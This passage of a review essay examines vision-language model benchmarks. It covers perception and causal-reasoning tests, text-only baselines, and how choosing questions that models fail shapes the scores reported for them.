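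Li, Xie and Kan (2024) built an earlier benchmark, *MVP-Bench*, to test whether a model's interpretation of an image changes when a single detail does. For example, a person carrying a shopping bag is an ordinary scene, but replacing the bag with a gun suggests a crime. They used image generators to make such changes, for example by dressing a woman as a security guard, and produced 530 pairs of original and altered pictures. Some questions were about details, such as whether the background is a laboratory, and others were about what the details suggest, such as whether the woman is carrying out an experiment.

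GPT-4o scored 74% on yes/no questions about details and 56% on yes/no questions about their meaning. People scored over 95% on a sample of the benchmark. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores suggests that it detected some changes without inferring what they meant, but only 62% of the images had both kinds of question, so the scores partly cover different images. The expected inference also sometimes didn't follow from the image. A woman in a laboratory isn't necessarily carrying out an experiment, but a model that answered no would be marked wrong. GPT-4o's scores are now of historical interest, but the method is still used. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks a similarly named video benchmark, MVPBench, which pairs clips that differ only slightly and have opposite answers to the same question.

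Faces and settings also suggest stock interpretations, which a model can repeat without working out what anyone intends. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) avoids this by using two psychology tests with little social detail. In the Director Task, a model has to act on what another viewer can see, for instance when some of the blocks on a table are hidden from that viewer. This separates seeing from inferring fairly well, because the model can see all the blocks and has to work out which ones the other viewer can't. The other test uses short animations of triangles whose movements people tend to describe in terms of intentions, such as one triangle coaxing another. The study compares each model with adults on both tests, since a model might resemble them on one and not on the other.

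*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) examines how models use their inferences about what others believe. In its test, MOSAIC, a model controls a character that has to use gaze, movement, facial expression and speech to influence what another character believes and chooses. The model can fail even if it detects every cue and correctly infers the other character's belief.

Models do well on some narrower social judgements, such as rating the emotions of the generated faces in Hallmen and colleagues' study. The cue there was always at the centre of a portrait, whereas in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* it may be anywhere in a crowd or in several minutes of video. This difference fits the idea that finding the cue is a large part of the difficulty, though the tasks also differ in other ways. The social scores have also risen quickly, from 27.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 46.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

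### Physical causes

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave five models from 2023 and 2024 some of the tests psychologists have long used to study people's sense of how objects behave. They began each test with simple questions about the image. For photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks, they asked for the background colour, then the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and finally whether the tower was stable.

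GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus named the colours well but did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a block tower was stable, and only GPT-4V's result was statistically significant. People also found the task hard, getting 65.6% right where chance is 50%. Poor physical reasoning may not explain the models' low scores, because a tower's stability depends on how far each block overhangs the one below, and a model can name every colour without judging those overhangs accurately.

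In a second test, models saw computer-generated towers of 6 to 19 blocks that were stable but might collapse if someone removed a block. The best model's count of the blocks was off by more than one on average, but GPT-4V and the much smaller Fuyu-8B still came close to people's accuracy when predicting how many would fall. When asked to rate how responsible a particular block was for the tower's stability, Claude 3 always answered 100, the maximum, and two other models always answered 50. Because these answers didn't change with the picture, they don't show whether the models failed to see or to reason.

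The models' clearest failure of inference came in a test of intuitive psychology, in which they had to infer an astronaut's preferences. The astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to reach care packages, and the route shows which terrain is tiring and which package the astronaut prefers. GPT-4V could count the packages, but its ratings of how tiring each terrain was and how much the astronaut wanted each package matched people's ratings only weakly, as did the other models' ratings. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (Schulze Buschoff et al., 2025) found that training on such tasks improved models on the same kind of task, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to other kinds of task or to images that looked different.

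*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses videos of everyday activities instead of diagrams and blocks. People recorded them from their own point of view while playing sports, cooking or repairing bikes. The questions ask what will happen next, what could have happened instead, what else might happen in the same situation, and why someone does something or how they could reach a goal. Each question has five options and comes in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and all five reordered. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, which a random guesser would do 4% of the time.

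The best model that Foss and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.7%, while 273 people without special training scored 84.8%. The way the questions were selected widened this gap. Foss and colleagues removed every question that a language model could answer in both versions without the video, which took out about 39%. This is a sensible protection against shortcuts, but it makes the remaining questions harder for models. They later removed the questions on which people's most common answer differed from the reference answer, which probably removed faulty questions but also made the test easier for people. The scores also don't measure causal reasoning alone, because 288 of the 793 questions only ask what the video shows.

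Models did especially badly on questions about what happens next and what else might happen. Foss and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning about space, time and physical principles, but some of their examples depend mainly on seeing. One question asks whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away. It counts as counterfactual because the ball hasn't got away, but the hard part is spotting a second ball on the blue floor near the wall. Another asks which way a climber will move next, which depends on noticing how the person's hands and the camera are moving. A third asks whether there is enough of a drink's ingredient left for another serving, which requires knowing what the person is making and comparing how much has been used with how much is left.

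Models can also do better on causal questions than on descriptive ones. Fuyang (Scott) Cui, a researcher at the University of Toronto, reports that a model trained to answer counterfactual questions about videos of moving objects scored 70% on those questions. It scored only 45% on questions about what actually happened, hardly better than before the training. In one case it correctly predicted a changed path but described a collision with a wall that never happened. Cui calls the model a "blind simulator" because it had apparently learned to answer from the wording of a question without using the video. A score on causal questions can therefore overstate how well a model both sees and understands.

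Other tests require less explanation. In *Pixels to Principles* (2025), models had to distinguish videos of physically possible events from videos of impossible ones. People got 80% right, while models including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen 2.5 VL had trouble doing better than chance. The study attributes the failure to the connection between vision and language, because the image encoder often kept the relevant information but the language model didn't use it. If so, the failure is not a missed cue in the ordinary sense or a mistaken inference about physics.

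Two benchmarks from 2026 are meant to check the steps between the evidence and the answer. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) introduces CausalPhys, which pairs each of more than 3,000 questions with an expert-drawn diagram of which objects, properties and events affect one another. Comparing a model's written reasoning with the diagram can show which link is missing, whereas a wrong answer alone can't. *CaST-Bench* (2026) uses video questions whose answers depend on several clues from different places and times. Models answered more accurately when their reasoning included a correct chain of causes tied to the right moments in the video. But that chain includes both the clues and the links between them, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the models had lacked.

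### Drawing the chain of causes

Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, tested whether models that explain causes fluently can also set them out step by step. They had GPT-4o write 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, at three levels based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. Level 1 asks what is visible, such as the colour of a beach umbrella. Level 2 asks what would happen if something changed, such as a strong wind blowing from the mountains. Level 3 asks how the scene would have differed under other circumstances, such as a holiday weekend.

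In one condition, which Hoang and Hasan call the Text-Only Probe although it includes the image, a model simply answers the question. In the other, it first writes a chain with arrows, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple", and then answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored answers and chains from 0 to 10 on 500 test photographs. The abstraction gap compares the two averages:

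AG = (T − C) / T

Here T is the average score for answers in the first condition and C is the average score for chains in the second. A gap of 0 means a model writes chains as well as answers, and a gap near 1 means it writes almost no acceptable chains. This gap differs from the perception–cognition gap because both T and C concern causes. Hoang and Hasan interpret a large gap as a sign that a model produces fluent language without understanding causal structure.

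Seven of the eight open models had gaps of 0.50 or more. The table shows four of the eight, with their level 3 scores and their gaps averaged over levels 2 and 3. The last column gives the share of replies in the requested format.

| Model | Answers | Chains | Abstraction gap | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.70 | 10.9% |
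| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | 0.84 | 9.0% |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 1.6% |

The gap grows as the share of correctly formatted replies falls. CogVLM2 replied with ordinary text and no chain 81% of the time, and LLaVA-RLHF left 76% of its replies blank. Most of these models' replies therefore contained no chain to assess, so their low scores are not evidence that they missed a visual cue or drew a wrong inference.

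Hoang and Hasan tested whether the arrows were the problem. Replacing them with commas widened MiniGPT-4's gap from 0.70 to 0.99 and narrowed Qwen-VL-Chat's only slightly. Asking for the answer before the chain helped more. Qwen-VL-Chat's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so it could state most of the causal steps once it had put the explanation into words, but MiniGPT-4's was still 0.54. Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they can't fully separate weak causal reasoning from difficulty with this kind of output.

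Hoang and Hasan also trained five of the models on 45,000 examples, including chains. MiniGPT-4's level 3 chain score fell from 2.05 to 0.54, and to 0.53 when it was trained without chains. A fall to almost zero suggests that something went wrong with the training or the format, because even a model with no grasp of causes should learn to put arrows between phrases from tens of thousands of examples. Hoang and Hasan instead infer that such training can't give a model the ability to represent causes if it lacks that ability. Qwen-VL-Chat's score rose from 4.28 to 6.47, while its accuracy on a test of which objects are present stayed about the same (83% before, 82% after). This is modest evidence that a model can get better at setting out causes without getting better at seeing.

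The high scores for answers are also hard to interpret. Anyone can say that a strong wind may topple beach umbrellas, or that a beach is busier on a holiday weekend, without looking at the photograph. If many of the questions are like this, a model can score 8 out of 10 through general knowledge and fluent writing, without noticing a cue in the photograph or inferring anything from it.

Two newer models did better. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.46 for its chains and had a gap of −0.006. The same model got 61.7% on *CausalVQA*, 23 points below people, so writing out a chain of causes for a photograph doesn't ensure correct answers about what will happen in a video.

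## Do models see as well as the gap assumes?

Studies of the perception–cognition gap assume that models see fairly well. The ten models in the second Visual Room study averaged 79% on perception, and the conditional formula in the first study excludes every image that a model described badly. But several of the wrong answers about causes and intentions came from misread details, as when GPT-6 Astra described taut plough chains as slack. In 2026, several research teams released tests that focus on seeing and require little background knowledge. Even the strongest models did poorly on most of them, which suggests that imprecise seeing often limits these models. Their scores depend a good deal on how the researchers chose the questions.

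### Puzzles for young children

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) picked about 100 example images from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They searched the internet for similar images and discarded those that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each image, and two experts had to confirm the answer independently. The final set has 388 questions of 22 types.

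Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, while GPT-5.2 averaged 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 14.2%. All three now have stronger successors. The table shows six of the 22 types.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule in a series of patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
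| Follow lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Find the figure that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find two identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Count stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

Each type has at most a few dozen questions, so small differences in score mean little. But GPT-5.2 found the rule in two thirds of the pattern puzzles and the odd figure in fewer than one in ten of the comparison puzzles. It did much better when it could reason from a few clearly distinct shapes than when it had to notice a slight difference between similar ones.

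Chen and colleagues think models lose detail when they turn shapes into words. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. People follow the lines with their eyes, but Gemini described each route in words ("curves down", "goes up") and swapped the ends of two lines.

Chen and colleagues also had image generators answer 280 of the questions by drawing on the picture, for example by tracing the route through the maze. Drawing should help if words are the main obstacle. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes. This is a weak test because the generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, but it gives little support to the idea that words are the main obstacle.

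The comparison with children is also less exact than it sounds. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to groups of 3-, 6-, 10- and 12-year-olds from a single school. Gemini scored above the 3-year-olds and about 20 points below the 6-year-olds, or about four questions. Some of the tasks involve more than seeing. The paper-folding questions require imagining a movement that the picture doesn't show, which other researchers might call reasoning.

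Two benchmarks from 2025 draw on tests psychologists use to measure people's perception. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) covers the seven skills of one such test, with tasks like matching a shape to its outline or its shadow. Results varied widely between models, but all of them showed weaknesses. *Do You See Me*, by Kanade and Ganu, draws on similar tests and grades its questions by difficulty, which earlier perception benchmarks had not done.

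Kanade and Ganu also found perception errors in 29% of one model's correct answers. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 solved most of the VRIQ puzzles that it had described wrongly. A model can therefore score well on questions that need reasoning while misreading a fair number of the images.

### What strong models still misread

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, based *PerceptionBench* on models' mistakes. They took leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks, looked for the earliest error in each wrong answer, and sorted these errors into types. Ten types concerned perception, including errors in counting, judging depth, locating things and reading text. They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions, each meant to require one of the ten perceptual abilities and little reasoning or knowledge.

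*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the leaderboard as of 21 September 2026. None of the sixteen models in the study reached 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 59.7%, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K3 with 58.5% and Claude Fable 5 with 57.2%. With 3,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

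An average perception score hides large differences between abilities, and models differ in their strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on locating things but 26.9% on questions designed to provoke hallucination, where a model reports something that isn't in the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 26 points worse at locating things and 24 points better on hallucination. The eight leading models averaged about 61% for locating things, 54% for counting, 50% for depth and 40% for hallucination.

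*HumanSightBench*, mostly by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance, set stricter conditions for its 2,876 questions. Three adults, who could zoom in on the image, each had to answer correctly and independently within 60 seconds. The researchers also removed questions that could be answered without the picture. Models got three attempts at each question, and one correct answer was enough.

Even so, the best score was GPT-6 Astra's 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max's 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra did well on some of the tasks that older models did badly on. It followed lines correctly in 84% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although there were only 25 such questions. It recognised 90% of the shapes in diagrams and similar images. But it answered only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and no other model did better.

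Before the researchers updated GPT-6 Astra's results, 461 of the questions had defeated all eight models on every attempt. The proportion was 16% of the whole set and 62% of the counting questions. Four of the shared failures show how varied the errors are:

- A speech bubble in a comic contains the letters "cirto". All four models whose answers the researchers print read "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt.
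- A panda is hidden in a pattern of zigzag stripes. The models answered cat, tiger or fox.
- A small fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. The models said that it was looking at the viewer.
- An image contains 106 rings of exactly the same colour as a marked one. The models' counts ranged from 16 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts.

The speech bubble reverses the usual idea of the gap. The models seem to have understood what kind of word belongs in a jagged bubble, and this expectation led them to misread the letters. The same tendency would often help in everyday use, where most odd spellings are mistakes.

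The ring question is less convincing. A person would have to count nearly two rings a second while comparing colours to finish in a minute, and questions that need extensive counting by hand should be rewritten or removed under the researchers' own rules. If other counting questions are similar, the low scores partly reflect tasks that are tedious for people too. Some of the errors may also be mistakes by the language model that marked the answers, since the researchers don't report checking its decisions by hand.

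### Right once and right every time

The strongest models make few mistakes on questions that are easy in a more ordinary sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, contains 544 simple tasks. One is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

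The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. The main score counts a family of four questions only if a model answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

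The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The five best models did far better, so their mistakes must cluster in a small number of families. They also solved every family when they had several attempts and needed only one success, so their remaining weaknesses are mostly questions that they sometimes get right. For these questions, a single attempt is a poor guide to whether a model can see something. If a model detects a detail three times out of four, researchers could sort the image as either perceived or misperceived based on one attempt.

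Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Perception errors can only occur on questions with images, which make up 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so these figures imply that wrong answers were at least about twice as common on questions with an image as on those without. Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning reduced visual errors much less than errors on text.

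A large share of a model's errors can still be a small number. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on about 2.2% of single attempts. Even if all those mistakes had been on image questions, it would have answered over 96% of the image questions correctly. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This doesn't show that the model sees better than people, because the human errors may have been slips of attention or misread questions. But it gives a much better impression of the model's vision than PerceptionBench, where the best model fails four questions in ten.

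### Choosing questions that models fail

Much of the difference between these scores comes from the role that models' mistakes played in the choice of questions.

| Benchmark | Role of models' answers in the choice of questions | What counts as a success | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | None in the steps described | One answer, averaged over three runs | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
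| PerceptionBench | Mistakes on 42 other benchmarks determined the ten abilities | A short answer that matches the reference | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% |
| HumanSightBench | Researchers removed questions that models found too easy | One correct answer in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Each family's original question had to cause at least one mistake among five models | One correct answer on a single attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% |

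Suppose that a model answers 95% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly, and researchers build a test from the other 5%. A second model may be just as good overall but make 60% of the same mistakes. It will score 40% on the new test. The everyday rate of mistakes that the two models share is

shared error rate = e × (1 − s)

where e is the first model's error rate on ordinary questions and s is the second model's score on the test. Here that is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. The 40% says how much the two models' mistakes overlap, and without e it says almost nothing about how often the second model misreads a picture in ordinary use.

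The effect depends on how strict the filter is. Kelly and colleagues tried each original question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it if any of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time would pass this filter 64% of the time (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 20). So the set contains many questions that models nearly always answer correctly, and the newer models' high scores are not surprising. Kelly and colleagues also collected examples that people had shared widely on social media, then chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This helps find embarrassing mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

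It is harder to tell how strict the HumanSightBench filter was. The researchers say they removed questions that models had mastered, but not which models they used, what cutoff they set or how many questions they removed. They warn that the scores describe the questions they kept and don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The counting scores of three models tested on both HumanSightBench and PerceptionBench show how much the choice of questions can matter.

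| Model | Counting on PerceptionBench | Counting on HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.8% | 4.6% |

HumanSightBench and PerceptionBench both use the label "counting", but counting scores on HumanSightBench are a third to a sixth of those on PerceptionBench, or lower, even though HumanSightBench was more lenient in allowing three attempts. The top two models also swap places, although the difference between 10.7% and 13.0% is only three questions out of 131.

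The reversal is clearer in the wider results. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K2.6 by at least 13 points on eight of the ten PerceptionBench abilities, but trailed it by five points on HumanSightBench overall (37.2% to 42.2%). Screening the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol or a closely related model would have this effect by removing many questions that GPT-5.6 Sol can answer. The subject matter could also explain part of the reversal, since reading text makes up 46% of HumanSightBench and Kimi K2.6 scored 18 points higher on that part. Without details of the screening, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

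PerceptionBench used models' mistakes only to choose which abilities to test. This still biases the set towards weak points, since abilities that models had mastered would produce few errors and might be left out. Its 60% ceiling is also out of date, because the September leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which scored 28 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on HumanSightBench and would probably exceed 60% on PerceptionBench.

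This can't explain BabyVision's low scores, because Chen and colleagues chose images for the skill they required and the clarity of the answer. The benchmark's questions, which include solving mazes and matching shadows, aren't representative of everyday pictures either. But the 44-point gap between adults and the best model is a fair measure of how the models of January 2026 did on those skills.

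### Good perception and poor perception

The plough picture shows how models can do well on one perception test and badly on another. A model that identifies horses, a blue plough and chains has described the scene correctly, and would answer most perception questions like those in Visual Room correctly. Judging whether the chains are straight or curved also takes perception, but it depends on seeing the exact path of a line, which is what BabyVision and HumanSightBench test.

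Naming the main objects in a scene is easier because a picture usually offers several clues to each one. A horse has a recognisable outline, legs, a mane and often a harness, and a model that misses two of these can still name it. The setting helps too, since an animal in front of a plough is unlikely to be a giraffe. An exact task has no such reserve. To count objects, a model has to find every one and include it only once. If it handles each object correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, then

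P(exact count of n objects) ≈ pⁿ

If a model counts each object correctly with probability p = 0.99, its total is right about 96% of the time for four coffee mugs and about 34% of the time for 106 rings. These figures are approximate because one missed ring and one counted twice would cancel out. A model could therefore do very well on the counting questions in Humanity's First Exam and fail most of those in HumanSightBench with the same skill. Following a line through a tangle is similar because one wrong turn at any crossing leads to the wrong end.

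Context can help a model name an object, but it can also make the model less accurate about exactly what is in the image. A farmyard makes "horse" more likely, and a comic's speech bubble made "grito" more likely. The zigzag panda is an odd case because the models seem to have used the stripes and ear shape, which suggest a tiger or a cat, without putting together the outline of the whole animal.

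How well models appear to see also depends on how strictly they are scored. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) checks models' descriptions of 1,038 detailed images against more than 10,000 points, and sharply penalises a description that gets an essential fact wrong, however good the rest is. Models often got individual details right but failed to get several required ones right in the same description. Averaging over details would give the same descriptions much higher scores.

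Studies of the perception–cognition gap can therefore count a missed detail as a failure of understanding, as with the error screen on the crashed laptop. This mistake has a larger effect the more a benchmark's cognition questions depend on seeing details exactly, as those in Humanity's Sixth Sense often did.

Tests of how accurately models see can't show how much of the gap comes from errors in seeing, because they don't also test whether models understand what the same pictures mean. The 73% figure from Humanity's First Exam has a similar limit. The exam's questions mostly involve counting, reading, comparing, following directions or describing a picture, so a weakness in interpreting feelings or intentions would hardly show up among the errors.

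Some researchers have extended the argument to tests meant to measure reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The puzzles are fairly simple for people but hard for models, and researchers commonly attribute this to weak reasoning. Wang and colleagues propose that models fail mainly because they misperceive the puzzles. The first version of VRIQ made a similar claim about its own puzzles, but the later version's results for GPT-4o weakened that claim.

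## How much of a score can be earned without the image?

Studies of the perception–cognition gap assume that a model needs the picture to answer a question about it. Researchers can check this by asking the same questions without the picture, which gives a text-only baseline. This baseline is often well above chance, as it was for Lee and colleagues' system on MMMU-Pro, because the wording of the question, the answer options and general knowledge all help narrow down the answer.

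### Two pictures for every question

Visual question answering has had this problem from the start. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined the dataset that Agrawal and colleagues had released the year before. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. The question writers could see the picture, so they rarely asked about objects that weren't in it, such as a clock tower.

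To fix this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second image for each question. They showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new image. A system without the images gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

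| System | Original dataset | Trained on the original, tested on the balanced one | Trained and tested on the balanced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Reads only the question | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Best system with images | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

On the original dataset, the system that read only the question earned 80% of the best system's score. Balancing reduced this to 73%. It didn't fall further partly because the balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second picture (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow), and in about 9% of cases the new answer was the same as the old one.

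The pairs also make it possible to check whether a system gets both pictures right, which is a stricter test than average accuracy. One system that was given images and trained on the original dataset gave the same answer to both pictures 60% of the time and got both right only 13.5% of the time.

### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

The question-only system of 2016 was a separate program trained without images. With today's multimodal models, researchers can leave the image out, and many models then answer as if it were there. In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures they never supplied, from chest X-rays to car number plates. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt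 included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing pictures 90–100% of the time.

Descriptions of the missing images were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another. When Asadi and colleagues asked it to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image 200 times, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal finding, and more often than it gave no diagnosis. The prompt in that experiment said that one image was attached, which gave the model some reason to assume there was one, but the same thing happens in practice when an upload fails.

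### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues call an answer based on a picture that isn't there a mirage. Their mirage score compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark in the two conditions:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three general and three medical, when tested without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

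A high mirage score partly reflects easy guessing. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For a model with three billion parameters, the uncorrected ratios were nearly the same on BLINK (0.83) and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematical diagrams (0.85). The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model needed the images much more on BLINK.

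The same correction changes the results for the larger models. The table applies it to two medical benchmarks with five answer options, using Asadi and colleagues' counts for three of their models.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
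| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case they tested, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The two rows for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so at least on these benchmarks the strongest model relied most on the images.

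Random guessing doesn't explain all the accuracy that models keep without the image. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy. *Same Reward, Different Skills* also reports that Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary questions with free-form answers, where random guessing earns almost nothing.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them. The training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice dataset, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

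This model can't read an X-ray, but it had an advantage over the radiologists because it had learned from 100,000 examples how ReXVQA's questions are built, for instance which findings tend to be correct options. The result is therefore evidence about the benchmark more than about medicine, and a high score on ReXVQA doesn't show that a system can read X-rays.

### Why being told to guess lowers the score

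Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the usual instructions, which referred to an image and required it to choose an option, either alone or with an added sentence telling it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the added sentence on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the sentence in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and equal in two.

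Asadi and colleagues' explanation is that the two prompts put the model into different modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. Otherwise it assumes there is an image, makes up a plausible one, and draws on patterns it would leave unused when guessing. This makes sense if the pictures people write questions about are fairly predictable, as the clock towers were. Some of the patterns may also come from the benchmarks, which are public and may have ended up in the training data. Merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

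The evidence for two modes is thin. It comes from one model and one wording, and the added sentence asked for a reason as well as telling the model that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. Probing a model's internal activations is a more direct way to look for such a mode.

A text-only baseline depends on the model's instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without the images, but Guo and colleagues had told it not to guess, so the score isn't comparable with the accuracies in *Mirage*. The model got 67 of the 522 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. Most of the 67 were questions with two possible answers. One of the others mentioned a "muddy channel" and rescue workers, from which the model correctly inferred a flood.

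### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then remove any question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the remainder with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard any remaining questions it can answer.

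Without the optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with images before and after.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% |
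| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The new order of the lower two isn't reliable, since they are about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and ten on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. The clearest change is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

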